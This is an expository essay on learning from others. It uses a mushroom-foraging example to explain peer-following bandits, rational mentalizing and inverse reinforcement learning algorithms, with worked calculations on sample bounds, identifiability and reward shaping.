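Suppose there are three kinds of mushroom, and after a few trials the forager's own probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Anna picks the first kind 90 per cent of the time, Ben picks the third kind 90 per cent of the time, and both split their remaining picks equally between the other two kinds. With c = 0.5, Anna scores 0.487, Ben scores 0.083 and the forager scores 0.244. The forager therefore follows Anna and picks the first kind almost every time, with far less experience than they would need to become this confident alone.

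In simulations with ten actions, the method did better than Thompson sampling alone when the learner could watch another learner, even a slower one. When the only peer chose at random or always picked the worst action, the learner soon went back to relying on itself. Adding three peers who always picked the worst action and two who picked at random didn't stop it from learning from a useful one. A rival method called TUCB did better with a perfect expert to follow, but badly when no peer was any good. Giving up some performance with a perfect expert seems reasonable when the learner doesn't know how good its peers are.

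It is a bad tradeoff for someone surrounded by deadly mushrooms, though. Before the forager has tried any, their own probabilities are all one third, so Anna and Ben get the same score. To tell who is reliable, the forager has to eat some mushrooms first and compare Anna and Ben with that experience. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't follow an expert from the start unless somebody tells the learner that there is one. In that case, a lower c gives the peer's behaviour more weight. They also leave it to future work to detect hazardous peers and to learn from others which actions to avoid. Their simulated rewards were always 0 or 1, so these limitations did not affect the tests.

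### When watching is worth the time

After finding somebody worth watching, a forager still has to decide how long to watch. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose that people compare what they expect to lose by watching with what they expect to lose by going ahead alone. The researchers call this "rational mentalizing" because the watcher has to work out what the other person wants and knows.

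To estimate the cost of watching, the model considers each hypothesis i about the other person's goal and beliefs. It simulates what that person would do next and calculates

Q = Σ pᵢ(kTᵢ + Cᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the hypothesis, k is the cost of watching for one step, Tᵢ is the number of steps until the watcher learns what they need or the hypothesis proves wrong, and Cᵢ is the cost of whatever the watcher still has to find out alone. If Q is lower than the cost of acting now, the watcher observes one more step and calculates again. With several people to choose from, the watcher picks the one with the lowest Q.

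Suppose the forager must eat one of two mushrooms and has no idea which is which. One is harmless, and eating the other loses it 10 points. If it picks now, its expected loss is 5 points. If it watches an expert first, it loses 1 point per patch. The forager thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that watching for three patches will show which mushroom is harmless, and a 20 per cent chance that the expert is after something else and three patches will reveal nothing. The expected loss from watching is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (3 + 5) = 4 points, so the forager should watch. If the bad mushroom lost it only 4 points, the expected loss would be 3.4 points from watching and 2 from picking now, so the forager should pick now. If the bad mushroom lost it 1,000 points, the expected loss would be 103 points from watching and 500 from picking now. Nearly all of that 103 comes from the case in which the expert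 reveals nothing, so the forager should look for another expert before eating anything.

Ying and colleagues tested the model with a game on a grid. To reach a treasure chest, players often needed an amulet from one of several wizards, but they didn't know which wizard had it. At each step they could either move or watch another character, who usually did know. Across four experiments, the correlation between the model's predictions and how much people watched was between 0.90 and 0.95.

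Simpler models did worse. In the first experiment, a version that ignored the other character's goals and beliefs had a correlation of 0.66, against 0.94 for the full model. A version that reasoned about the other character but didn't weigh the costs reached only 0.06, partly because it kept watching when the wizards were so close that people went and looked.

This is good evidence that people are sensible about watching when a mistake means a few extra steps. They might not be as sensible about mushrooms, where a mistake can do much more harm and the harm is much harder to estimate. The calculation also depends on whether the watcher has roughly the right hypotheses. If the forager never considers that the villager might be gathering mushrooms to poison rats, watching will make them more confident without making them safer.

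Language models may copy others less selectively. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) put sixteen copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a network and had them search a grid for the highest payoff over fifteen rounds. Each agent could see where three neighbours had searched and what they had earned. The agents' copying depended mainly on where their neighbours were and much less on how much they had earned. Agents that used a standard statistical search method with the same information earned more.

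The language-model agents also tended to start near the centre of the grid. Adding one sentence that instructed them to choose their first location at random improved the group's payoff by more than three times the estimated difference between the best and worst networks. This fits Rogers' argument quite well, since neighbours who have all searched the same place can learn little from each other.

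He and colleagues tested only one language model, and they note that behaviour varies a lot between generations of models. Newer ones may copy more sensibly. An easy check before relying on one would be to show it two neighbours who differ only in how much they earned, and see whether it follows the one who earned more.

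## Inferring the reward by watching an expert

A forager who watches an expert can copy their picks, or use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to work out from those picks what a mushroom's colours and patterns are worth. IRL is passive when the learner only watches. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes copying as learning how an expert does a task and IRL as learning why. A forager who knows why the expert picks some mushrooms can judge one that the expert never came across.

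### From picks to weights

The forager has to record what the expert left as well as what they took. If the forager only sees a basket full of solid red mushrooms at the end of the day, solid red could be good, or the only other mushrooms in the woods that day could have been striped blue. So for each patch, the forager notes the three mushrooms and which one the expert picked. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the problem is "inverse" because the record doesn't include the rewards.

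The forager also needs to know some things before watching. They must know which features to write down and which options the expert really had, since an expert who didn't notice a mushroom behind a log did not turn it down. And they need an assumption about how the expert's picks depend on the rewards. The usual one is that the expert is noisily rational, which means that better mushrooms are likelier picks but not certain ones:

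P(a) = exp(β w·φ(a)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(a′)),

where the sum runs over the mushrooms in the patch. If β is 0, the expert picks at random, and as β grows, they almost always take the best. At β = 1, a mushroom worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely a pick.

The procedure is then an application of Bayes' rule.

1. List the candidate reward functions and decide how plausible each one is before any watching.
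2. For each patch, use the formula to work out how likely the expert's pick was under each candidate.
3. Multiply each candidate's plausibility by that likelihood, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
4. When it is the forager's own turn, pick the mushroom with the highest reward, averaged over the candidates according to their plausibility.

Suppose the forager considers only two hypotheses and finds them equally plausible. Hypothesis A is the true set of weights. Under hypothesis B, only the pattern counts, with spotted worth +2, solid 0 and striped −2. The expert has β = 1, and the forager watches two picks.

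| Patch | Mushroom | Worth under A | Chance of pick under A | Worth under B | Chance of pick under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spotted red (taken) | +1 | 0.49 | +2 | 0.87 |
| 1 | Striped green | +1 | 0.49 | −2 | 0.016 |
| 1 | Solid blue | −2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Striped green (taken) | +1 | 0.67 | −2 | 0.016 |
| 2 | Spotted blue | −1 | 0.09 | +2 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Solid red | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.12 |

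After the first pick, B's share rises from 50 per cent to 0.87/(0.87 + 0.49), or 64 per cent. The pick was less likely under A, because the expert could just as well have taken the striped green mushroom. The forager has therefore moved towards the wrong hypothesis, even though the expert chose well. The second pick, a striped green mushroom, raises A's share to 96 per cent, because under A it is the best mushroom in that patch, while under B an expert would take it about once in 63 times.

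The second patch is so informative because its best mushroom under A is different from its best under B. In a patch of spotted green, solid red and striped blue, by contrast, spotted green is best under both hypotheses. A forager who starts from even odds and sees the expert take it will raise the probability of A only to 52 per cent. We can measure how informative a patch is by averaging the log of the ratio between the two likelihoods over the picks an expert would make if A were true. The average is 2.46 for the second patch and 0.04 for this one, so about sixty patches like this one would provide as much evidence as the second patch. A forager who only watches can't choose the patches, so how fast they learn depends on which mushrooms happen to grow together.

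The 96 per cent figure is also fragile. An expert with the true weights would take spotted blue from the second patch 9 per cent of the time, and that mistake would have left B at 94 per cent. If the forager assumed β = 3 instead of 1, the same two picks would favour A by nearly 80,000 to 1, so overestimating the expert's reliability can make the forager far too confident. The result also depends on which candidates are considered. If there were a third, under which only colour counts, with green worth +2 and blue −2, and all three started out equally likely, the two picks would leave A at 74 per cent, the colour hypothesis at 23 and B at 3. If each of the six features could have any whole-number value from −2 to 2, there would be 15,625 candidates, and many would still be plausible after two picks.

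### When one choice leads to another

In the mushroom patches, a pick shows what the expert wants right now, but on a walk, the expert's choice of path may not. Suppose the expert comes to a fork and always picks whatever grows along the path they take. The left path has a spotted red mushroom and, further on, a spotted green one. The right path has only a solid green mushroom. The expert goes left, even though the spotted red mushroom is worth +1 and the solid green one is worth +2. A forager who didn't know about the spotted green mushroom would wrongly conclude that spotted red is better than solid green.

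To learn from sequences of actions, the learner also has to know where each action leads. A Markov decision process describes this with a set of states (the situations the expert can be in) and a probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. It usually also has a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes each later step count for less. With γ = 0.9, the left path is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and the right path is worth 2. The formula for the expert's picks stays the same, except that Q(s, a) replaces the immediate reward. Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the discounted rewards that follow it.

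This means IRL takes much more computation. To check how well a candidate reward function explains the expert's walk, the learner first has to work out how someone with those rewards would plan.

### The main algorithms

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace a version of the question back to control theory in the 1960s. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into reinforcement learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In their simplest case, the learner knows the expert's entire policy and assumes it is optimal. If the expert takes action a₁ in state s, then a₁ must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would:

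Σ [P(s′|s, a₁) − P(s′|s, a)] V(s′) ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Here V(s′) is the value of starting in state s′ and following the expert's policy. If R lists the reward of each state and P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, then V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Every condition is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum subject to such inequalities, can find rewards that satisfy all of them.

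Rewards of zero everywhere also satisfy these conditions, so Ng and Russell needed a way to choose among the solutions. They maximised the total margin by which the expert's action beats the second-best one, capped the size of each reward, and subtracted a penalty λΣ|R(s)| that favours rewards of zero in most states. For the three mushrooms at the fork, with a cap of 3 and a small λ, the programme gives spotted red +3, spotted green +3 and solid green −3. These values explain the left turn, but a forager who believed them would avoid solid green mushrooms, which are really worth +2. With λ above 1, all three values would be 0.

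Few experts can state their whole policy, so Ng and Russell also gave a version that works from recorded trajectories, the sequences of states an expert passes through. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe it as an important first step that is not very practical or efficient.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on recovering the true reward. They wanted a policy that does as well as the expert's by the expert's own standard, even if the learner never finds out what that standard is. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the mushroom world. The value of a policy π is then

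w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), list how much of each feature the policy collects on average, with later steps discounted. At the fork, the left path collects 0.9 green, 1 red and 1.9 spotted, and the right path collects 1 green and 1 solid. A learner who collects nearly the same features as the expert will earn nearly the same reward, whatever the weights are. More exactly, if the distance between the two lists is at most ε and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the two policies' values differ by at most ε. The algorithm reduces that distance step by step.

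1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list does as well as the expert to within ε. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the agent can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average features close to the expert's. With k features, the algorithm needs at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds, times a logarithmic factor. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the approximation.

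Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, also estimates how sure the learner should be, which neither earlier method does. It extends the calculation for the two patches to sequences. The learner starts with a prior over reward functions and computes the likelihood of each recorded action from its Q-value, assuming that all later choices would be perfect. Since there are too many reward functions to list, the algorithm moves among them at random. It proposes a small change to the current reward function, solves the decision process again, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on how much better or worse the new function explains the record. In the long run, it visits each region of reward functions in proportion to that region's posterior probability. A cautious forager could sample these functions and eat only what is safe under nearly all of them. Rawat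 and Rust add that Ng and Russell's margin method amounts to choosing the single most probable reward function under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be zero.

The margin methods also treat the expert as a clear winner over every alternative, which real people often aren't. Ziebart and colleagues took a different approach in 2008 with maximum entropy IRL, which they revised in 2010. Many policies can match the expert's feature expectations. They chose the most random of these, since it assumes the least beyond what the record shows. In the later version, the policy that solves this problem turns out to be noisily rational:

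Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′),
V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),
π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The middle equation uses a smooth function in place of a maximum, so the value of a state accounts for randomness in the expert's later choices. The algorithm finds the weights by repeating three steps.

1. Solve these equations for the current weights to get a policy.
2. Simulate that policy, or calculate forwards, to find the features it would collect on average.
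3. Update the weights by w ← w + α(μ(expert) − μ(π)), where α is a small step size.

The difference in step 3 is the gradient of the log likelihood, the direction in which changing the weights makes the record more probable fastest. A feature's weight rises if the expert collects more of it than the model predicts and falls if the expert collects less. If all the weights start at zero, the model gives each path at the fork a probability of one half, so the predicted averages are 0.95 green, 0.5 red, 0.95 spotted and 0.5 solid. An expert who always goes left collects 0.9, 1, 1.9 and 0. The first update changes each weight by α times the difference, which is +0.95 for spotted, +0.5 for red and −0.5 for solid. The difference for green is only −0.05 because both paths offer nearly the same amount of it, even though green is the most valuable feature. If the expert never goes right, the fit keeps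 improving as the weights grow, so the designer has to cap them or penalise large ones.

The 2010 revision matters when actions have uncertain results. Rawat and Rust explain that the original method counted randomness in the world as well as in the expert's choices, which biased it towards risk. The revised method counts only the randomness in the choices, so it is safer for learning about dangers such as poison.

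### What the algorithms cost to run

| Method | What it added | What the learner must have | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | Conditions that any fitting reward must meet | The expert's whole policy and the transition probabilities | One linear programme |
| Feature matching | A guarantee of near-expert performance | Trajectories, features and a way to find the best policy for a given reward | One planning problem per round |
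| Bayesian IRL | A measure of uncertainty | Trajectories, a prior, a value for β and the transition probabilities | One planning problem per proposed reward |
| Maximum entropy IRL | One best-fitting reward for an expert who makes errors | Trajectories, features and the transition probabilities | One planning problem and one forward pass per update |

These methods are slow because they plan repeatedly. Each sweep of the simplest planning method takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, for which a sweep could take about a billion operations. A program needs far fewer if it considers only moves between neighbouring cells. The larger problem, which such shortcuts don't solve, is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of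 variables, so ten variables with ten levels each make ten billion states.

Researchers have mostly dealt with this by approximating. Guided Cost Learning (2016) replaces hand-picked features with a neural network and improves the policy only a little between reward updates instead of solving the planning problem each time. Adversarial IRL (2018) trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and extracts a reward from that network. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which the inventors of adversarial IRL disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A robot that had learned only to imitate failed completely, while one with a reward from adversarial IRL developed a new crawling gait. The proof that this method finds the right reward applies only if an action always has the same result in a given state and the reward depends only on the state, which would exclude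 many real problems.

### The same model in economics

Economists independently developed nearly the same method, which they call dynamic discrete choice. They observe how workers choose between job offers, or how doctors choose treatments, and estimate the preferences behind those choices. In their version, each option has a reward that the observer can model plus a random shock that only the expert sees, such as a wormhole on the far side of a mushroom. The expert's choices therefore look random only to the observer. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choices follow the same exponential formula as before.

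Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, this model and maximum entropy IRL predict exactly the same behaviour from the same rewards. The forager therefore can't tell from any record of states and actions whether an expert who passed over the best-looking mushroom chose partly at random or had a reason the forager couldn't see. The difference matters because a hidden reason might be a warning.

Economists mostly use the inferred preferences to predict how people would respond to a change. In an example from Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under a very high tax on new cars to estimate their preferences, then computed what would happen under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Denmark had little history of lower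 car taxes from which to predict these effects directly.

In 1993, Hotz and Miller showed how to reduce the computation by estimating the expert's policy directly from the record and using it to avoid replanning for every candidate reward. With k known features, their method only has to solve a system of linear equations k + 1 times, all at the start. The reward estimates are less precise because errors in the estimated policy carry over into them.

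### How much watching is enough

Abbeel and Ng proved that feature matching succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of recorded trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

With six features, γ = 0.9 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, about 6,600 trajectories are enough to come within 1 of the expert's total discounted reward, which can be at most 10. This is a worst-case bound, so a learner may need far fewer in practice. But the number rises with the square of the precision, and accounting for rare disasters requires a lot of precision. If death is a thousand times as bad as the best mushroom is good, then scaling the weights to fit the theorem makes the best mushroom worth only about 0.001. An ε of 0.01 still leaves room for roughly a 1 per cent chance of death, and even that requires about 66 million trajectories under the bound.

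Recent theory is more encouraging about ordinary accuracy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyzes a form of maximum entropy IRL that learns from n expert trajectories. Earlier bounds on the excess error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing the error tenfold took a hundred times as many trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many are enough. This holds for the squared error in the reward's weights and for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, the same average log ratio used earlier to measure how much each patch could teach. They also prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights when each action has only one possible result and the model is correct.

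In the mushroom example, a forager could probably learn to predict an expert's picks after an afternoon of watching, provided the patches vary and the expert really is noisily rational. The forager has four quantities to estimate instead of six, because adding the same amount to the rewards for all three colours, or for all three patterns, doesn't change the expert's picks. When β = 1, the standard large-sample formula gives an expected divergence per pick of about 4/(2n) after n picks. After 100 picks this is 0.02, half the divergence between hypotheses A and B in the easy patch.

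The theorem assumes that the learner can plan in the expert's world and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The 1/n rate applies only once there are enough trajectories. If no such reward explains the expert's behavior exactly, the estimate approaches the one that comes closest. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present no experiments and say that empirical work should examine how their results carry over to practical problems.

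They also assume that the trajectories are independent of each other. Following one expert through a whole season produces a single long record, in which each situation depends on the one before. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) prove error bounds for that case in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner first estimates the expert's policy and then reconstructs a reward from it by least squares. Many rewards fit the same policy, and least squares selects one by convention, so more data brings the learner closer to that reward, which may not be the expert's own.

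### Where people use IRL

Route planning suits IRL well because a map already shows which turns a driver could take and where each one leads, and because a bad route only delays the driver. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes held back for testing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The theorems deal with small sets of weights, but this reward function has more than three parameters per trip, so the improvement in the routes is better evidence that the method works than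 any of the bounds.

Engineers working on self-driving cars infer reward functions from human drivers, both to predict where other vehicles will go and to guide their own vehicles on unfamiliar roads. In a commercial application from 2026, Lee and colleagues used readers' decisions to pay for the next chapter of serialised fiction to infer what those readers want. They found that making the weaker episodes free can increase later purchases. Unlike the forager and the household robot, the publisher learns others' rewards to increase its own revenue.

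IRL is now a fairly small part of research on imitation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review 31 papers in detail and classify five as IRL. That count reflects their own selection of papers, but they also note that interest in IRL has fluctuated over the years.

Language-model training is a borderline case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite language-model alignment as a problem where demonstrating good behaviour is easier than specifying a reward. Developers commonly train a model to copy example answers and learn a reward separately, by asking people to compare answers. However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a policy p to demonstrations by maximum likelihood is equivalent to their form of IRL with rewards β log p(a|s), where β sets the weight of the entropy bonus. A language model that has learned to predict an expert's answers therefore already contains a reward function,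 which scores each word by the log of the probability that the model gives it. But that function only restates the policy, so an agent that optimised it with the same entropy bonus would write exactly as the model already does.

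## What watching an expert cannot settle

A reward function is identifiable if enough data could single it out. Watching an expert often isn't enough, because different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour. The forager has to get the missing information elsewhere or choose among the reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour.

### Is the picked mushroom edible?

If every colour were worth 4 points less than in the true table, spotted green would be worth −1 and striped blue −7, and all nine kinds would be harmful. But an expert who has to take one mushroom from every patch would still make each pick with the same probability, because the differences in value between mushrooms would be the same. However many picks the forager watched, it couldn't tell whether the expert was choosing the most nourishing mushroom or the least harmful one.

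The forager can find out if the expert is also free to eat nothing, provided the forager knows what eating nothing is worth to the expert. If it is worth 0 and the expert is noisily rational, then

R(a) = (1/β) log(P(a)/P(nothing)).

In a patch of spotted red, solid red and striped blue mushrooms, an expert with the true table and β = 1 eats the spotted red one 57 per cent of the time and nothing 21 per cent of the time. The natural log of 0.57/0.21 is 1, the value of spotted red. If every colour's value were 4 points lower, the expert would eat nothing 94 per cent of the time.

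Kang explains that economists use the same method for sequences of choices. It works if one action in every state has a known value. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, because Rust could specify the cost of a new one.

An error in the known value carries over to every mushroom. If the expert is so hungry that eating nothing is worth −2 to them, and the forager assumes it is worth 0, the forager overrates every mushroom by 2. Spotted blue, which is worth −1, then appears to be worth +1. A forager who learns from a starving villager may therefore eat harmful mushrooms, even if the villager knows exactly what each mushroom does.

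Picks don't fix the unit of worth either, because doubling every worth and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The forager can learn that the gap in worth between green and red is twice the gap between spotted and solid, but not whether either gap is worth an hour's walk.

Even if the forager knows β, it learns very little from refusals about how bad a mushroom is. Suppose an expert with β = 1 can either eat a certain mushroom or eat nothing, and refuses it 1,000 times in a row. The chance of this is 96 per cent if the mushroom is worth −10, and practically 100 per cent if it is worth −1,000. A forager that initially thought the two values equally likely would now give −1,000 a probability of 51 per cent. It therefore learns to avoid the mushroom, but not how careful to be with lookalikes.

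### Mushrooms the expert never met

The forager can learn from seeing the expert refuse a mushroom, but not from mushrooms the expert never came across. If nothing blue grows where the expert lives, the value of blue doesn't affect how likely the expert is to make each pick, so watching those picks doesn't change the forager's belief about blue.

Suppose blue is the worst colour, but the forager starts with an estimate of 0 for every colour and is equally unsure about each. The expert's picks show that green is worth 2 more than red. The forager's estimates move to about +1 for green and −1 for red, because these are the smallest changes that explain the difference. Blue stays at 0, so in a new wood the forager will wrongly prefer blue mushrooms to red ones with the same pattern.

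Features can fill some of these gaps, but only if the worth of a combination is the sum of its features' worths. If green and stripes are harmless separately but deadly together, adding their worths won't predict the danger.

What an observer can learn also depends on which mushrooms grow together. If every patch contained mushrooms of only one colour, the expert could handle all nine kinds for years without revealing anything about colour.

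### Rewards now and rewards later

When one choice leads to another, the forager also has to work out whether the expert wanted the thing they picked or what it led to. The table shows three sets of worths that explain the expert's choices at the fork in the woods equally well. The next step is again discounted by 0.9.

| | True worth | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted red, first on the left path | +1 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
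| Spotted green, further along the left path | +3 | −2 | +8 |
| Solid green, on the right path | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Discounted total, left path | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Both alternatives come from the true worths by potential shaping. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and change the rewards to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The expert gains a state's discounted potential when it enters the state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole walk, these gains and losses cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting point, which is the same for every path. In the table, only the clearing where the spotted green mushroom grows has a nonzero potential, which is 5 in the first alternative and −5 in the second. Shaping changes the value of every option in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a noisily rational expert's choices either.

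Designers often add bonus rewards to help an agent learn, which is called shaping, but these bonuses can accidentally change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this never happens if the designer assigns a number to each state and sets the bonus to the next state's discounted number minus the current state's number. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

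Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that fits a noisily rational expert in a given environment. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)v(s′)

produces exactly the observed policy π. No other reward does. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves one free number per state. If all of them are 0, the result is the reward function that only restates the policy, like the one inside a trained language model. Kang notes that Magnac and Thesmar had proved the equivalent result for economists in 2002, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have now extended such results to infinitely many states and actions.

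In the mushroom patches, assuming that a mushroom is worth the same everywhere removes most of this ambiguity. If its worth could differ from patch to patch, there would be 252 rewards to find and 84 free numbers, one for each patch. With the assumption, only one free number remains, the missing zero point.

An expert who never makes mistakes reveals even less, because the forager can't judge from the frequency of errors how much better one path is than the other. If the expert always goes left, the forager learns only that the path on the right isn't better. The solid green mushroom could be almost as good as everything on the left, or deadly. If no path leads to a third clearing, the forager can't learn anything about what grows there by watching the expert.

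### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest comparing the ambiguity that a data source leaves with the ambiguity that an application can tolerate. A forager who will only ever face the expert's own choices can tolerate a lot, because all three columns of the table lead to the same decision at the fork, and the missing zero point makes no difference to someone who has to pick a mushroom anyway.

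The ambiguity matters once the environment changes. Suppose someone has already taken the spotted red mushroom. The left path is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the forager should still go left. But if the forager believes the first alternative, they value the left path at −1.8 and go right.

This is consistent with the proof by Ng and colleagues that shaping is harmless in every environment. The difference is that the forager attached the bonus to the mushroom instead of the clearing. In the first alternative, 4.5 of the points for the spotted red mushroom belong to reaching the clearing. If the forager had recorded them that way, they would still collect those points on the way to the spotted green mushroom and would value the left path at 2.7. Because they credited the mushroom, they lose the points when it disappears but still take the deduction for leaving the clearing.

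Cao and colleagues connect this to a criticism the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People change their behaviour when a government changes its policies, so a pattern that fits past behaviour may not predict what they will do next. The same problem affects any machine that learns from people in one place and works in another.

### Learning from more than one expert

A second expert can help if they want the same things as the first but face different circumstances. Suppose the first expert has β = 1 and goes left 85 per cent of the time, which means the left path is worth 1.7 more to them than the right. The second has the same tastes and β but is less patient, and counts the next step at only half its worth. They go left 62 per cent of the time, which means a difference of 0.5. The spotted green mushroom counts for 0.9 of its worth to the first expert and 0.5 to the second, so 0.4 times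 its worth is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2, and it is worth 3. The forager can then work out that solid green is worth 1 more than spotted red, which rules out both alternatives in the table.

Cao and colleagues prove that watching two such experts is enough to identify the whole reward function up to a constant, if their discount factors or the effects of their actions differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment has the same effect as shaping it with another potential in the second. An observer who watches both experts then can't tell the original reward from the shaped one.

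Even when the method works in principle, it can take too much data. To estimate the spotted green mushroom's worth with a standard error of 1 point, the forager needs to watch each of these two experts make about 75 walks. If the second expert's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the forager would need about 150,000 walks from each.

The forager also has to know both discount factors and be right that the experts have the same tastes. If the impatient expert likes solid green 1 point more than the first expert does, the same calculation gives spotted green a worth of 5.5. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also assumes that the experts share one reward function, so neither result covers a village where people disagree about food.

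A single expert may be enough if their walks have a known end. The last pick before dark depends only on what is in front of the expert, because there are no later mushrooms to plan for. The forager can then work backwards from the last pick to earlier ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this can identify the reward up to a constant if rewards stay the same throughout the walk, the expert could reach every state in the same number of steps, and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently varied states. The forager also has to watch many separate walks, since each provides only one last pick.

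Another remedy is to assume that the reward has a particular form. Adversarial IRL, for example, assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Kang shows that even when training fully succeeds and an action taken in a given state always has the same result, the method recovers only the log of the expert's action probabilities. Any further information about the reward has to come from the assumption.

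### What everybody avoids

People with different tastes may still avoid the same dangers. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that uses this shared avoidance to infer which places are forbidden to everyone. The algorithm sorts recorded walks into groups with similar preferences and estimates a reward function for each group. It then marks a place nobody visited as forbidden if doing so makes the recorded walks sufficiently more likely.

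The same reasoning applies to mushrooms. Suppose the forager's estimates imply that an expert would take a certain mushroom 20 per cent of the time when it is available. If experts pass it over in 20 patches, that record is about 87 times as likely with a ban on the mushroom as it would be without one. If the estimates had implied only 1 per cent, the record would be just 1.2 times as likely with a ban. Avoidance is therefore strong evidence of danger only when the mushroom would otherwise be attractive, so a deadly mushroom that also looks unpleasant is much harder to detect this way.

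Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm on small grids with two simulated experts, one who preferred grass and one who preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. Over 50 runs, the algorithm found on average 96 per cent of the forbidden squares, and 87 per cent of the squares it marked were forbidden. It also marked some harmless squares that neither expert had any reason to visit. A forager that avoided those harmless squares would miss a few meals, but entering a forbidden square that the algorithm had failed to mark could be fatal.

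A version that assumed everyone had the same taste found nearly as many forbidden squares, 94 per cent, so these tests don't show that separating the experts by taste makes the method much safer. The algorithm also requires the number of expert types in advance, and it can represent only absolute bans, so it couldn't represent a mushroom that is safe in small amounts.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

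Without more information, the forager has to act on the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the expert's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods into three groups. Many methods pick one reward function arbitrarily, which works if the pick happens to be a good one. Some choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and others choose the policy with the smallest average regret.

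The last two methods depend heavily on which reward functions are in the set, even though they sound safer. Suppose the forager can now also eat nothing, for a reward of 0, and knows that spotted red is worth 1 more than the average mushroom but not what the average is worth. If the average lies between −3 and 3, eating the spotted red mushroom loses at most 2 points compared with eating nothing, while refusing it could mean missing out on 4. The forager should therefore eat it under the worst-case method, and also under averaging if all values in the range are equally likely. If the average could be as low as −1,000, eating could lose 999 points, and the forager should refuse under both methods.

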